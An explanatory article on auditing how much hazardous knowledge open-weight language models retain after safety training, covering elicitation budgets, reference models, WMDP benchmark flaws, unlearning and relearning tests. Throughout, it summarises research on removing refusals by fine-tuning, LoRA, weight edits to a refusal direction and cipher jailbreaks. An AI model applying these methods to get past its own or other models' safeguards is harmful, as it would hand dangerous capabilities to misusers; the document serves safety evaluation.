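# Auditing what capabilities open-weight models retain after safety training

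## What an audit of retained capability measures

A large language model is a program that predicts text using its parameters, also called weights. These are numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the largest models, that training gradually adjusts. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining, when developers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and correct its predictions of what comes next. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge then, and that removing knowledge afterwards is hard. A model can learn dangerous material even if no developer includes it on purpose, because text broad enough to teach university biology will probably also teach some virology.

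Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training is later training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or suppresses harmful knowledge. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. The company pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. For safety training, it generated answers under a written policy, removed those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. It then used reinforcement learning, in which an automated judge scored new answers and training favoured the high-scoring ones. In the company's conversational tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, so its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing, is about 11%.

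The same model scored 52% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems on which human experts scored 21.1%. Those questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so they were unlikely to trigger refusals from Beam. Beam therefore retains considerable relevant knowledge despite its low compliance.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, usually without access to the training data. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month,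 because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies. A developer also cannot see what happens to the copies, because they run on other people's machines, where the owner can switch off any filter that came with the model.

An audit of an open-weight model needs to measure more than how the model behaves at release. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that the right quantity to measure is what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the model through fine-tuning.

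### What a low score can mean

A released model may do badly on an auditor's test of a dangerous subject because it refused to answer, because its answers didn't reflect the knowledge it has, or because it lacks that knowledge.

On World-Class Biology, a set of 96 advanced questions with free-form answers, Reflection reports that Beam got 37.9% right and refused 4.9%. Excluding refusals, its accuracy was 39.8%. The company did not count refusals separately on three other biology tests, so those scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Excluding refusals also makes models harder to compare, because two models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets of questions.

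Another approach, used in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), is to measure willingness and knowledge separately and multiply them. In a made-up example, a model that answers 10% of harmful requests and gets 70% of harmless but related questions right has an "effective" dangerous capability of 7%. If compliance rises to 90%, the product becomes 63%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges that this is only a proxy, because a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, in which case the product is too high.

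Failures to show knowledge are harder to catch, and some have trivial causes. Three of Reflection's tests used a template with a dollar sign in front of the answer letters. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the grading software would have treated clear answers as missing if the company had not stripped the sign out first. A clumsy prompt or an unfamiliar question format can also hide knowledge. An audit of an open-weight model most needs to catch cases where safety training has suppressed knowledge that stays in the weights.

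Before concluding that a model lacks knowledge, an auditor has to rule out other explanations for a low score. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one such explanation on a model they had pretrained on text without material related to biological threats. The model scored low on a multiple-choice test, possibly because it had too little practice with the format. They fine-tuned it on almost 99,000 documents of unrelated multiple-choice questions, and its score rose by only about two points, which makes real ignorance the likelier explanation.

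Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify the model with the function that its parameters and architecture compute, and treat prompts, filters and the procedure for picking output words as background conditions of the test. That choice is debatable for closed products, because customers never use the function directly. It suits open weights, because people download the function itself and set the background conditions themselves. Capability is therefore what a model can do under some elicitation method, whether or not it does so by default.

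*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model needs training to acquire. This distinction becomes hard to apply when an auditor fine-tunes the model, because the same run can uncover old knowledge and teach new knowledge.

### The elicited score

Elicitation is any method, such as prompting, tools or fine-tuning, that an auditor uses to bring out a model's best performance on a task. How much it brings out depends on what the auditor can spend. The elicitation budget is the data, computing power and expertise available for the job, and the elicited score is the best score reachable within a stated budget. For a model M and a budget B,

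E(M, B) = the maximum of S(M, m) over all methods m that cost no more than B,

where S(M, m) is the test score of M under method m.

An audit's budget depends on which actor it is meant to represent, and Tse and colleagues describe four kinds. Ordinary users don't modify weights and rely on tools already in circulation. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data comparable to the model developer's own. Setting the budget by the least skilled actor of concern would be a mistake, because a capable team can publish a modified copy that ordinary users can download.

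Budgets have no standard unit either. Researchers measure them in training steps, tokens, computing power or hours of work, and Casper and colleagues list this inconsistency among the reasons published tests are hard to compare. Readers can learn little from a claim that a model resisted fine-tuning unless they know how much fine-tuning was done and on what data.

Every test gives only a lower bound on the elicited score, because that score is the maximum over all methods within the budget and an auditor tries only some of them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. People can also change the weights. In the same study, the best prompting method raised a model's score on a biology test from 70% to 75%, even though it was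 an ordinary model with no special suppression of biology. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), lists as an open question how much further scores could rise after release with stronger elicitation.

If an auditor tries fifty methods on the same few hundred questions and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck and may be higher than the true one. The usual fix is to choose the method on one set of questions and report its score on another.

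A low result after a thorough search is evidence that the model retains little of the capability. A wider search makes that evidence stronger, so a low result from only a handful of prompts is very weak evidence.

### Retained capability and the reference model

A high elicited score shows that someone with the auditor's budget can get that performance out of the model, but not where the performance came from. If the auditor fine-tuned on virology papers, the fine-tuning may have restored knowledge the model had before safety training, or it may have added new knowledge from the papers.

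A reference model is a comparable model that never saw the material in question. Give it the same budget, and whatever it gains it must have gained during the test. Retained capability, the ability a model already held after safety training, is then the difference:

retained capability = E(audited model, B) − E(reference model, B).

In an example with invented numbers, two safety-trained open-weight models, A and B, each score 27% on a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. An auditor fine-tunes both on the same 1,000 passages of relevant text. Each model also has its own reference model, which the auditor fine-tunes on the same passages. The reference model is the same size as its counterpart and built the same way, but was pretrained without the relevant text.

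| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Its reference model after fine-tuning | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | 66% | 34% | 32 points |
| Model B | 27% | 66% | 64% | 2 points |

Models A and B look identical without the fourth column. But A's reference model reached only 34% by learning from those passages, so most of A's rise must come from knowledge it already had. B is a larger model that learns quickly, and its reference model learned nearly as much from the same text. The two-point difference between them is within the noise for this kind of test.

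If the auditor instead uses 100,000 passages, model A reaches 68% and its reference model reaches 65%. Measured retained capability drops from 32 points to 3, although the original model A is unchanged, because training on more passages gives the reference model the capability that A already had. A figure for retained capability therefore can't be interpreted without its budget, and small budgets are usually more informative.

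Each elicited score in the subtraction is a lower bound, but the difference between them can be too high or too low. An auditor who tunes the method more carefully for the audited model than for the reference model will report too much retained capability, and one who does the reverse will report too little. Giving both models the same budget therefore has to include putting the same effort into finding what works for each.

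After 1,000 passages, A and B both score 66%, so they are equally useful to a person planning harm, wherever the ability came from. An audit should report this elicited score to help assess the danger. It should also report retained capability to help assess whether safety training removed anything and how much of the ability available to an attacker came from the developer's own pretraining.

In practice, a suitable reference model is hard to obtain. It should match the audited model in everything except the missing material, which normally means pretraining a second model from scratch. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released are one of the few public sources of such pairs. Most released models have no counterpart, so auditors use another model of similar size, whose training differs in ways they can't fully know.

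### WMDP, a proxy benchmark

Publishing a test made of real weapons questions would be dangerous, so researchers use proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge that correlates with dangerous knowledge. The most widely used is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and which cost more than $200,000 to build. Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything that reviewers flagged as sensitive.

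An audit that tests a proxy depends on how closely the proxy tracks the capability of interest. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the general problem with a man who claims to recognise forged Ming vases. Testing him on Yuan vases helps only so far as the two are alike. Li and colleagues could check their public biology questions against 122 others they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on both sets, before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from an already trained model. Accuracy on the two sets was close each time. This is encouraging, but it amounts to four comparisons, and the withheld questions are also multiple choice.

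Refusals barely affect the scores. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the 1,273 questions in the current biology part, and the other three models refused none. All four scored between 78% and 86%.

The answer options contain clues that can raise scores without any knowledge of biology. On the biology part, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They then showed three language models only the four options, without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. Their own unfiltered model, which is smaller, scored 53% on the full test with the questions included.

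If a model's score rises from 27% to 46% after fine-tuning, the model might have recovered suppressed biology knowledge, or it might have learned to choose long answers. A reference model given the same fine-tuning should learn the same habit, so subtracting its result removes part of the error. An audit without a reference model can't make this correction.

One remedy is to remove the questions that models can answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 that all three models answered correctly this way, when independent guessing would have produced about 20. They removed these and called the remaining 868 the robust set. Their unfiltered model scored 53% on the full test, but 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the robust set.

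The discarded questions still measured some knowledge of biology, though. A model that the same team pretrained with the strongest filtering scored 49% on them, 24 points below the unfiltered model. On the robust set the gap was only 8.5 points. Presumably a model with some knowledge of virology can often pick the true statement out of four without seeing the question, while a model with none has only length and phrasing to go on. Discarding these questions removes shortcuts, but it also seems to remove some evidence of what the models learned about biology.

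The other remedy takes the options away. In answer-likelihood scoring, also called cloze scoring, the model sees the question alone and never compares the four answers. The auditor computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question:

score(a) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

where q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length n matters because every extra token adds another negative term, and without the division short answers would nearly always win. Some questions don't survive the change, such as those with "both A and C" among the options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 of them and kept 1,076. The method is harder on models, and it has a weakness of its own: a correct answer in unusual wording can lose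 to a false one that reads smoothly. Since the two remedies go wrong in different ways, a result that holds under both is more convincing than either alone.

Neither makes WMDP a test of what a person could do with the model. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may still lack the reasoning to combine facts into the long sequence of steps a weapon requires. They also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. If the developer has tried to suppress that knowledge, a low score supports this conclusion only if auditors have also tried to elicit the knowledge, for the reasons above.

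Multiple-choice questions test factual recall. They do not directly measure the other things a harmful project needs, which include planning, equipment, hands-on skill and the ability to notice what went wrong. Reflection likewise warns that its own knowledge tests do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's work at the bench. In Reflection's results, Beam ranked first of 13 models on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, scoring 61%, about twice the reference score for human experts. It ranked eleventh on a computer task in which models had to design DNA fragments using software tools. The exact ranks deserve little weight, because the design task had only ten items and the leading scores on the knowledge test were a point apart, but a reader who saw only Beam's knowledge score would not have guessed its result on the design task.

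## Fine-tuning and prompting tests on models trained to refuse

If safety training only teaches a model to refuse, a copy without the refusals should do as well on a knowledge test as the original. Researchers can check this on an open-weight model by weakening the refusals in a copy and giving both versions the same test. Matching scores mean the original already had the knowledge. A lower score for the modified copy suggests the modification damaged the copy. A higher score could mean the modification restored knowledge or taught new knowledge.

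### Fine-tuning results from 2023 to 2026

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave 330 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B (seven billion parameters), and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples raised its share of clearly harmful answers from under 2% to almost 90%.

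Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs between the two experiments because they used different standing instructions. People who customise a model for ordinary work can therefore weaken its safety training without meaning to.

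These experiments measured models' willingness to answer but did not test their knowledge. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) measured both in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They spent less than $200 fine-tuning the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the modified copy refused 5. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63. MMLU tests general knowledge, so the result did not establish that hazardous knowledge in particular had survived.

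Refusals in newer models are still easy to weaken. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models from five families on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points, reaching 91.7% in one. In the main experiments, training on general instructions and answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases, while training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly did not. Changing only the random seed shifted compliance by as much as 26 percentage points, so an auditor who fine-tunes a model once and finds its refusals intact might get a different result with another seed.

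Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, also weakened refusals with harmless data in 16 models, including the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning remained brittle under kinds of tampering that need fewer resources and no training.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

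In 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a public toolkit that tests a model's hazardous knowledge before and after removing its refusals. The case study in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers Meta's Llama 3 instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The team measured compliance with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, which another language model had written. An automated grader decided whether each answer complied. They measured knowledge with the biology part of WMDP. They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it wrote, so even a model that would refuse the question gets a score.

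The toolkit multiplies the two measures, as described above, and defines the safety gap as the change in the product:

safety gap = (accuracy × compliance, after removal) − (accuracy × compliance, before removal)

If removing a model's safeguards lowers its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.69 and raises its compliance from 0.05 to 0.95, the product of the two rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.69 × 0.95 = 0.656, so the safety gap is about 0.62.

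The table shows the team's biology results for copies fine-tuned on a few dozen harmful examples. The products and gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
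| 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The accuracy column matters most for retained capability. Compliance rose by at least 55 points in every model, while accuracy changed by no more than one point. The models were already this accurate before they were modified, so the knowledge cannot have come from fine-tuning, and no reference model is needed to establish this.

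Testing only the released version is misleading. Before removal, the 405B model's product makes it look about as harmless as the 1B model, because most of the larger models refused nearly everything even though they knew more. After removal, the 405B model's product is twice the 1B model's.

FAR.AI's main finding is that the gap grows with model size. This holds overall, but the gap dips at 70B because that model already complied with 18% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. Greater knowledge explains only part of the growth. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance after fine-tuning by a factor of about 1.4, so higher compliance accounts for a little under half of the increase in their product.

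The team also removed refusals by editing the weights without training, which worked better on the mid-sized models. The 8B and 70B models then complied with 98% and 99% of requests, so the product of compliance and accuracy (0.73 and 0.81) was nearly equal to accuracy alone. The gap therefore depends on how thoroughly the auditor removes refusals. In a summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) caution that the toolkit has only these two methods and that its small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do.

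### Problems with multiplying accuracy by compliance

The product gives credit for guessing. A model that knows no biology and answers every request would score 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 by blind guessing. The standard correction rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.60. In the table, the 1B model's accuracy falls from 0.57 to 0.43 and the 405B model's from 0.85 to 0.80. Their products after removal are then 0.25 and 0.64, which makes the larger model about 2.6 times as capable by this measure, rather than twice. The correction strengthens FAR.AI's finding about size because guessing inflates small models' scores most. The corrected figures are still too high, because always picking the longest answer beats random guessing.

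Multiplying accuracy by compliance also hides which of the two is low. Accuracy of 0.90 with compliance of 0.40 gives 0.36, and so does the reverse. The two cases may be similar for a company that keeps its weights private. They are very different for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can easily raise compliance, but supplying missing knowledge is harder. The model with 0.90 accuracy could soon reach a score of about 0.85, while the other could not exceed 0.40 without learning more biology.

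The gap can mislead in the same way, since a model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the product after removal is also small. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the other family in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the 1.5B version complied with 75% of the biological weapons questions before modification, so its gap was only 0.03. The 72B version started at 21% and had a gap of 0.60. More than half of the difference between the two gaps comes from the larger model being better at refusing.

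Multiplication is also valid only if willingness and knowledge are unrelated across questions. If a model would comply with half of the questions in a set and can correctly answer half of the set, the product is 0.25. But the true share of useful answers could range from zero, if the model refuses exactly the questions it could have answered, to 0.50, if it refuses exactly those it couldn't.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote WMDP questions without the answer options and put each one repeatedly to two 8B models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended versions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. This is some evidence that knowledge and willingness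 are roughly unrelated, as the multiplication requires, but it comes from two small models and fairly harmless questions.

The same experiment shows retained knowledge without any tampering, because the model picks the right answer to a question it declines to discuss. Picking an answer from four options is easier than producing it, though, so this doesn't establish how good the refused answer would have been.

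### Why refusals come off and knowledge stays

Safety training often changes little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. They took harmful requests x with harmful answers y and, at each token position k, measured how differently the two models predicted the next token:

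D(k) = KL( p_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. D(k) was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which means the safety-trained model's later predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

A model can look safe just because its answers open with a refusal. The Llama 2 7B base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the figure to 2.1%, presumably because people rarely write such a phrase and then provide what they refused. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching a model to open with an apology, and little in the training teaches it more than that. Training examples rarely show a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful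 answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised.

Refusal also seems to involve a small part of the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of intermediate numbers. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that suppressing one direction largely disabled refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal involves more than one direction. Refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests, for example, have distinct directions, although these share a common core.

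These findings suggest that hazardous knowledge will survive safety training. A model learns biology from a very large amount of text in pretraining. If safety training then mostly adjusts the first few words of an answer, or a few internal directions, it would not erase that knowledge. Undoing the adjustment should raise compliance without changing accuracy, which is what the FAR.AI team measured. The argument is indirect, because none of these studies located the knowledge inside the model.

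Cao and colleagues tested a rival explanation for why fine-tuning weakens refusals, that the model forgets which requests are harmful. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained each probe to tell harmful from harmless requests in an original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in all 138 versions. But at the last position before the answer starts, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

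The fine-tuned models still encoded whether a request was harmful but answered anyway, so forgetting does not explain the lost refusals. However, a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The experiment also tested recognition of harm, so it is evidence only by analogy that hazardous knowledge survives.

Common training methods suppress unsafe answers only shallowly, but this may change. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens. Deeper suppression could make refusals harder to remove, but the model might still retain the knowledge. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the ease of removing refusals to the capabilities that remain in the parameters, which unlearning tries to remove.

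### What prompting can and can't prove

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't add knowledge to them. If a prompt gets a safety-trained model to answer a long series of difficult questions correctly, and neither the prompt nor any search tool supplies the answers, then the model already knew the answers or could work them out. Fine-tuning may itself teach the model the answers, so a successful prompt is unusually clear evidence of retained capability, and it requires no comparison with a reference model.

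A failed prompt proves much less, because a different one might have worked. Even when the model answers, the prompt may have caused a wrong answer. Many of the prompts that get past refusals are elaborate. They can bury the question in a story, translate it or put it into code, so the model has to handle that as well as the question.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much this costs. Nobody can easily grade answers to truly dangerous questions, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used eight methods to get past those refusals and counted how many of the resulting answers were right. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

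tax = (original accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the mathematics questions right. One method of bypassing refusals cut accuracy by 91% in relative terms, so only about 8% of the answers the model gave were correct. Other methods, including fine-tuning, largely preserved accuracy. How often a method got the model to answer did not predict whether the answers were right. In a separate test, two methods got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of mathematics questions reworded to sound criminal, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

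The researchers found no sign that larger models lost less capability, but later work on stronger models found that the more capable ones did. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreak prompts on five of Anthropic's Claude models. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Most of the prompts encoded the question in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Losses were larger on tests that demand reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 12.0% on WMDP biology.

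The two results aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of wording the question for each prompt and kept the best score, which makes the loss look smaller. They also counted a question the model failed to answer as wrong, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left such questions out. The Claude models are closed, so their figures are only a rough guide to open-weight models. Still, the difference between Haiku and Opus is large, and all the models went through the same procedure. As open-weight models improve, auditors should expect fewer of them to give clumsy answers that understate their capabilities.

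An auditor can measure how much a jailbreak prompt itself lowers accuracy by using the same prompt with harmless questions that the model normally gets right. If the score on those questions also collapses, a low score on the hazardous questions is weak evidence about what the model knows.

### Compliant answers that aren't competent

Removing refusals can also damage a model, and a multiple-choice test may miss the damage. The FAR.AI team had another language model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the 1B model's rating from 0.80 to 0.58 and the 8B model's from 0.93 to 0.70, while the 405B model's fell by only 0.05. Neither of the smaller models scored lower on the biology part of WMDP, which only requires a model to favour the right letter. The product of accuracy and compliance therefore doesn't reflect the worse answers. Removing refusals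 by editing the weights directly left the trivia ratings almost unchanged, so the damage came from the fine-tuning rather than the loss of refusals.

Fine-tuning sometimes changes the knowledge score itself. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless conversations, Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on the computer security questions, and the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.51 to 0.55 on the biology ones. Fine-tuning can make a small model better at the test format, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that safety training had been hiding anything. If the score falls, an attacker could still use the original model for questions it doesn't refuse, so the unmodified version also counts towards the elicited score.

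Compliance scores have a different weakness, which is that they can count useless answers as successes. Lermen and colleagues detected most refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request", a method that counts any other output as compliance, including gibberish. Graders built from language models are better at this. Cao and colleagues used two, with separate labels for refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and the two agreed 98.7% of the time on whether an answer complied. But these labels don't measure accuracy, so both graders would pass a confident, well-organised answer that named the wrong reagent.

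Checking the content of a dangerous answer takes an expert. Nikolić and colleagues point out that using a language model instead raises the question of whether that model is expert enough. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* avoids this problem by taking its knowledge score from WMDP. The study did not check whether the answers to its biological weapons questions were correct, and FAR.AI did not publish reference answers because a set of correct ones would be dangerous.

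## Relearning tests on models trained to forget

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, so that an attacker who disables its refusals still cannot obtain that knowledge from it. Auditors check whether unlearning worked by running relearning tests, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

### How RMU and circuit breaking work

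Most unlearning methods fine-tune a model on two collections of text. The forget set contains material the model should forget, such as papers on enhanced pathogens, and the retain set contains material it should still know. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a number called the loss, which in unlearning usually has one part for each set.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) comes from Li and colleagues, who also built WMDP. On forget-set text, RMU pushes the model's activations towards a random, meaningless pattern. On retain-set text, it keeps them close to those of the original model. Both *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) restate the loss, which is

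L = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) denotes the activations of the model being trained, and h₀(x) denotes those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a fixed random unit vector, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, has no fixed target. The method, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), turns the activations for harmful text away from the direction they used to have:

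L = a × average over forget text of max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + b × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖

The cosine is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first part is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The numbers a and b set the relative weight of the two parts.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and a passage about pathogens produced (3, 4). With u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 10, RMU would push these activations, and those for every other forget-set passage, to (8, 6). Circuit breaking would accept (4, −3), (−8, 6) or any other pair at right angles to (3, 4).

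Both losses depend only on activations, and neither measures whether the facts are still in the weights. A model could minimise either loss by learning to recognise hazardous text and scramble its activations in response.

The results look good on ordinary tests. RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr 7B, an open-weight chat model, from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to chance, while its MMLU score fell by only one point. Li and colleagues also tested an early version of their method by using probes to try to read the answers from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But RMU removed too much, as scores on MMLU's introductory virology questions dropped sharply. Li and colleagues presented unlearning mainly as a protection for closed models, where the provider controls access to the weights.

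### The held-out-facts test

When fine-tuning restores an unlearned model's score, the auditor has to work out whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it again from the fine-tuning data. If there is no suitable reference model, the auditor can choose fine-tuning data that can't teach the answers in the test.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on this idea. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the original model would have learned a different date, but a model that had truly unlearned the date should come out the same in either case. In symbols,

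I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another. One of their datasets asks in which years events of the 20th century happened. Another is a version of WMDP without overlapping questions or questions that test skills.
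2. Unlearn all of these facts, limiting the loss of accuracy on other material to 5% of its original level.
3. Divide the facts into a training group of 628 and a test group of 157.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training group.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test group, which the fine-tuning did not include.
6. Put the original model through the same fine-tuning and test, and compare.

Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if fine-tuning on some of the facts restores accuracy on the test group, the model must still have held the test group's facts. This can happen because unlearning tends to hide all the facts in a similar way, so undoing the effect for some of them undoes it for the rest.

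Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = test accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / test accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning

In an example with invented numbers, the test group has 100 four-option questions. The unlearned model gets 30 right before fine-tuning and 66 after it, and the original model gets 75 right after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%. Guessing inflates this rate, since a model that knew nothing would get about 25 right and show a recovery rate of 33%. Subtracting those 25 from both scores gives 41/50, or 82%.

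In the experiments, mainly on Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with RMU and each of two other methods. One of these two, gradient difference, trains the model to predict forget-set text badly and retain-set text well, and the other trains it on wrong answers.

Sampling error was at most about 5.5 points in each score. Deeb and Roger picked the best training settings by accuracy on the test group, which makes the recovered scores slightly too high, but this bias is far too small to explain a near-complete recovery. They also tried much stronger unlearning on the dates. Most of the forgotten dates came back even when RMU had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on other material had fallen to 25%.

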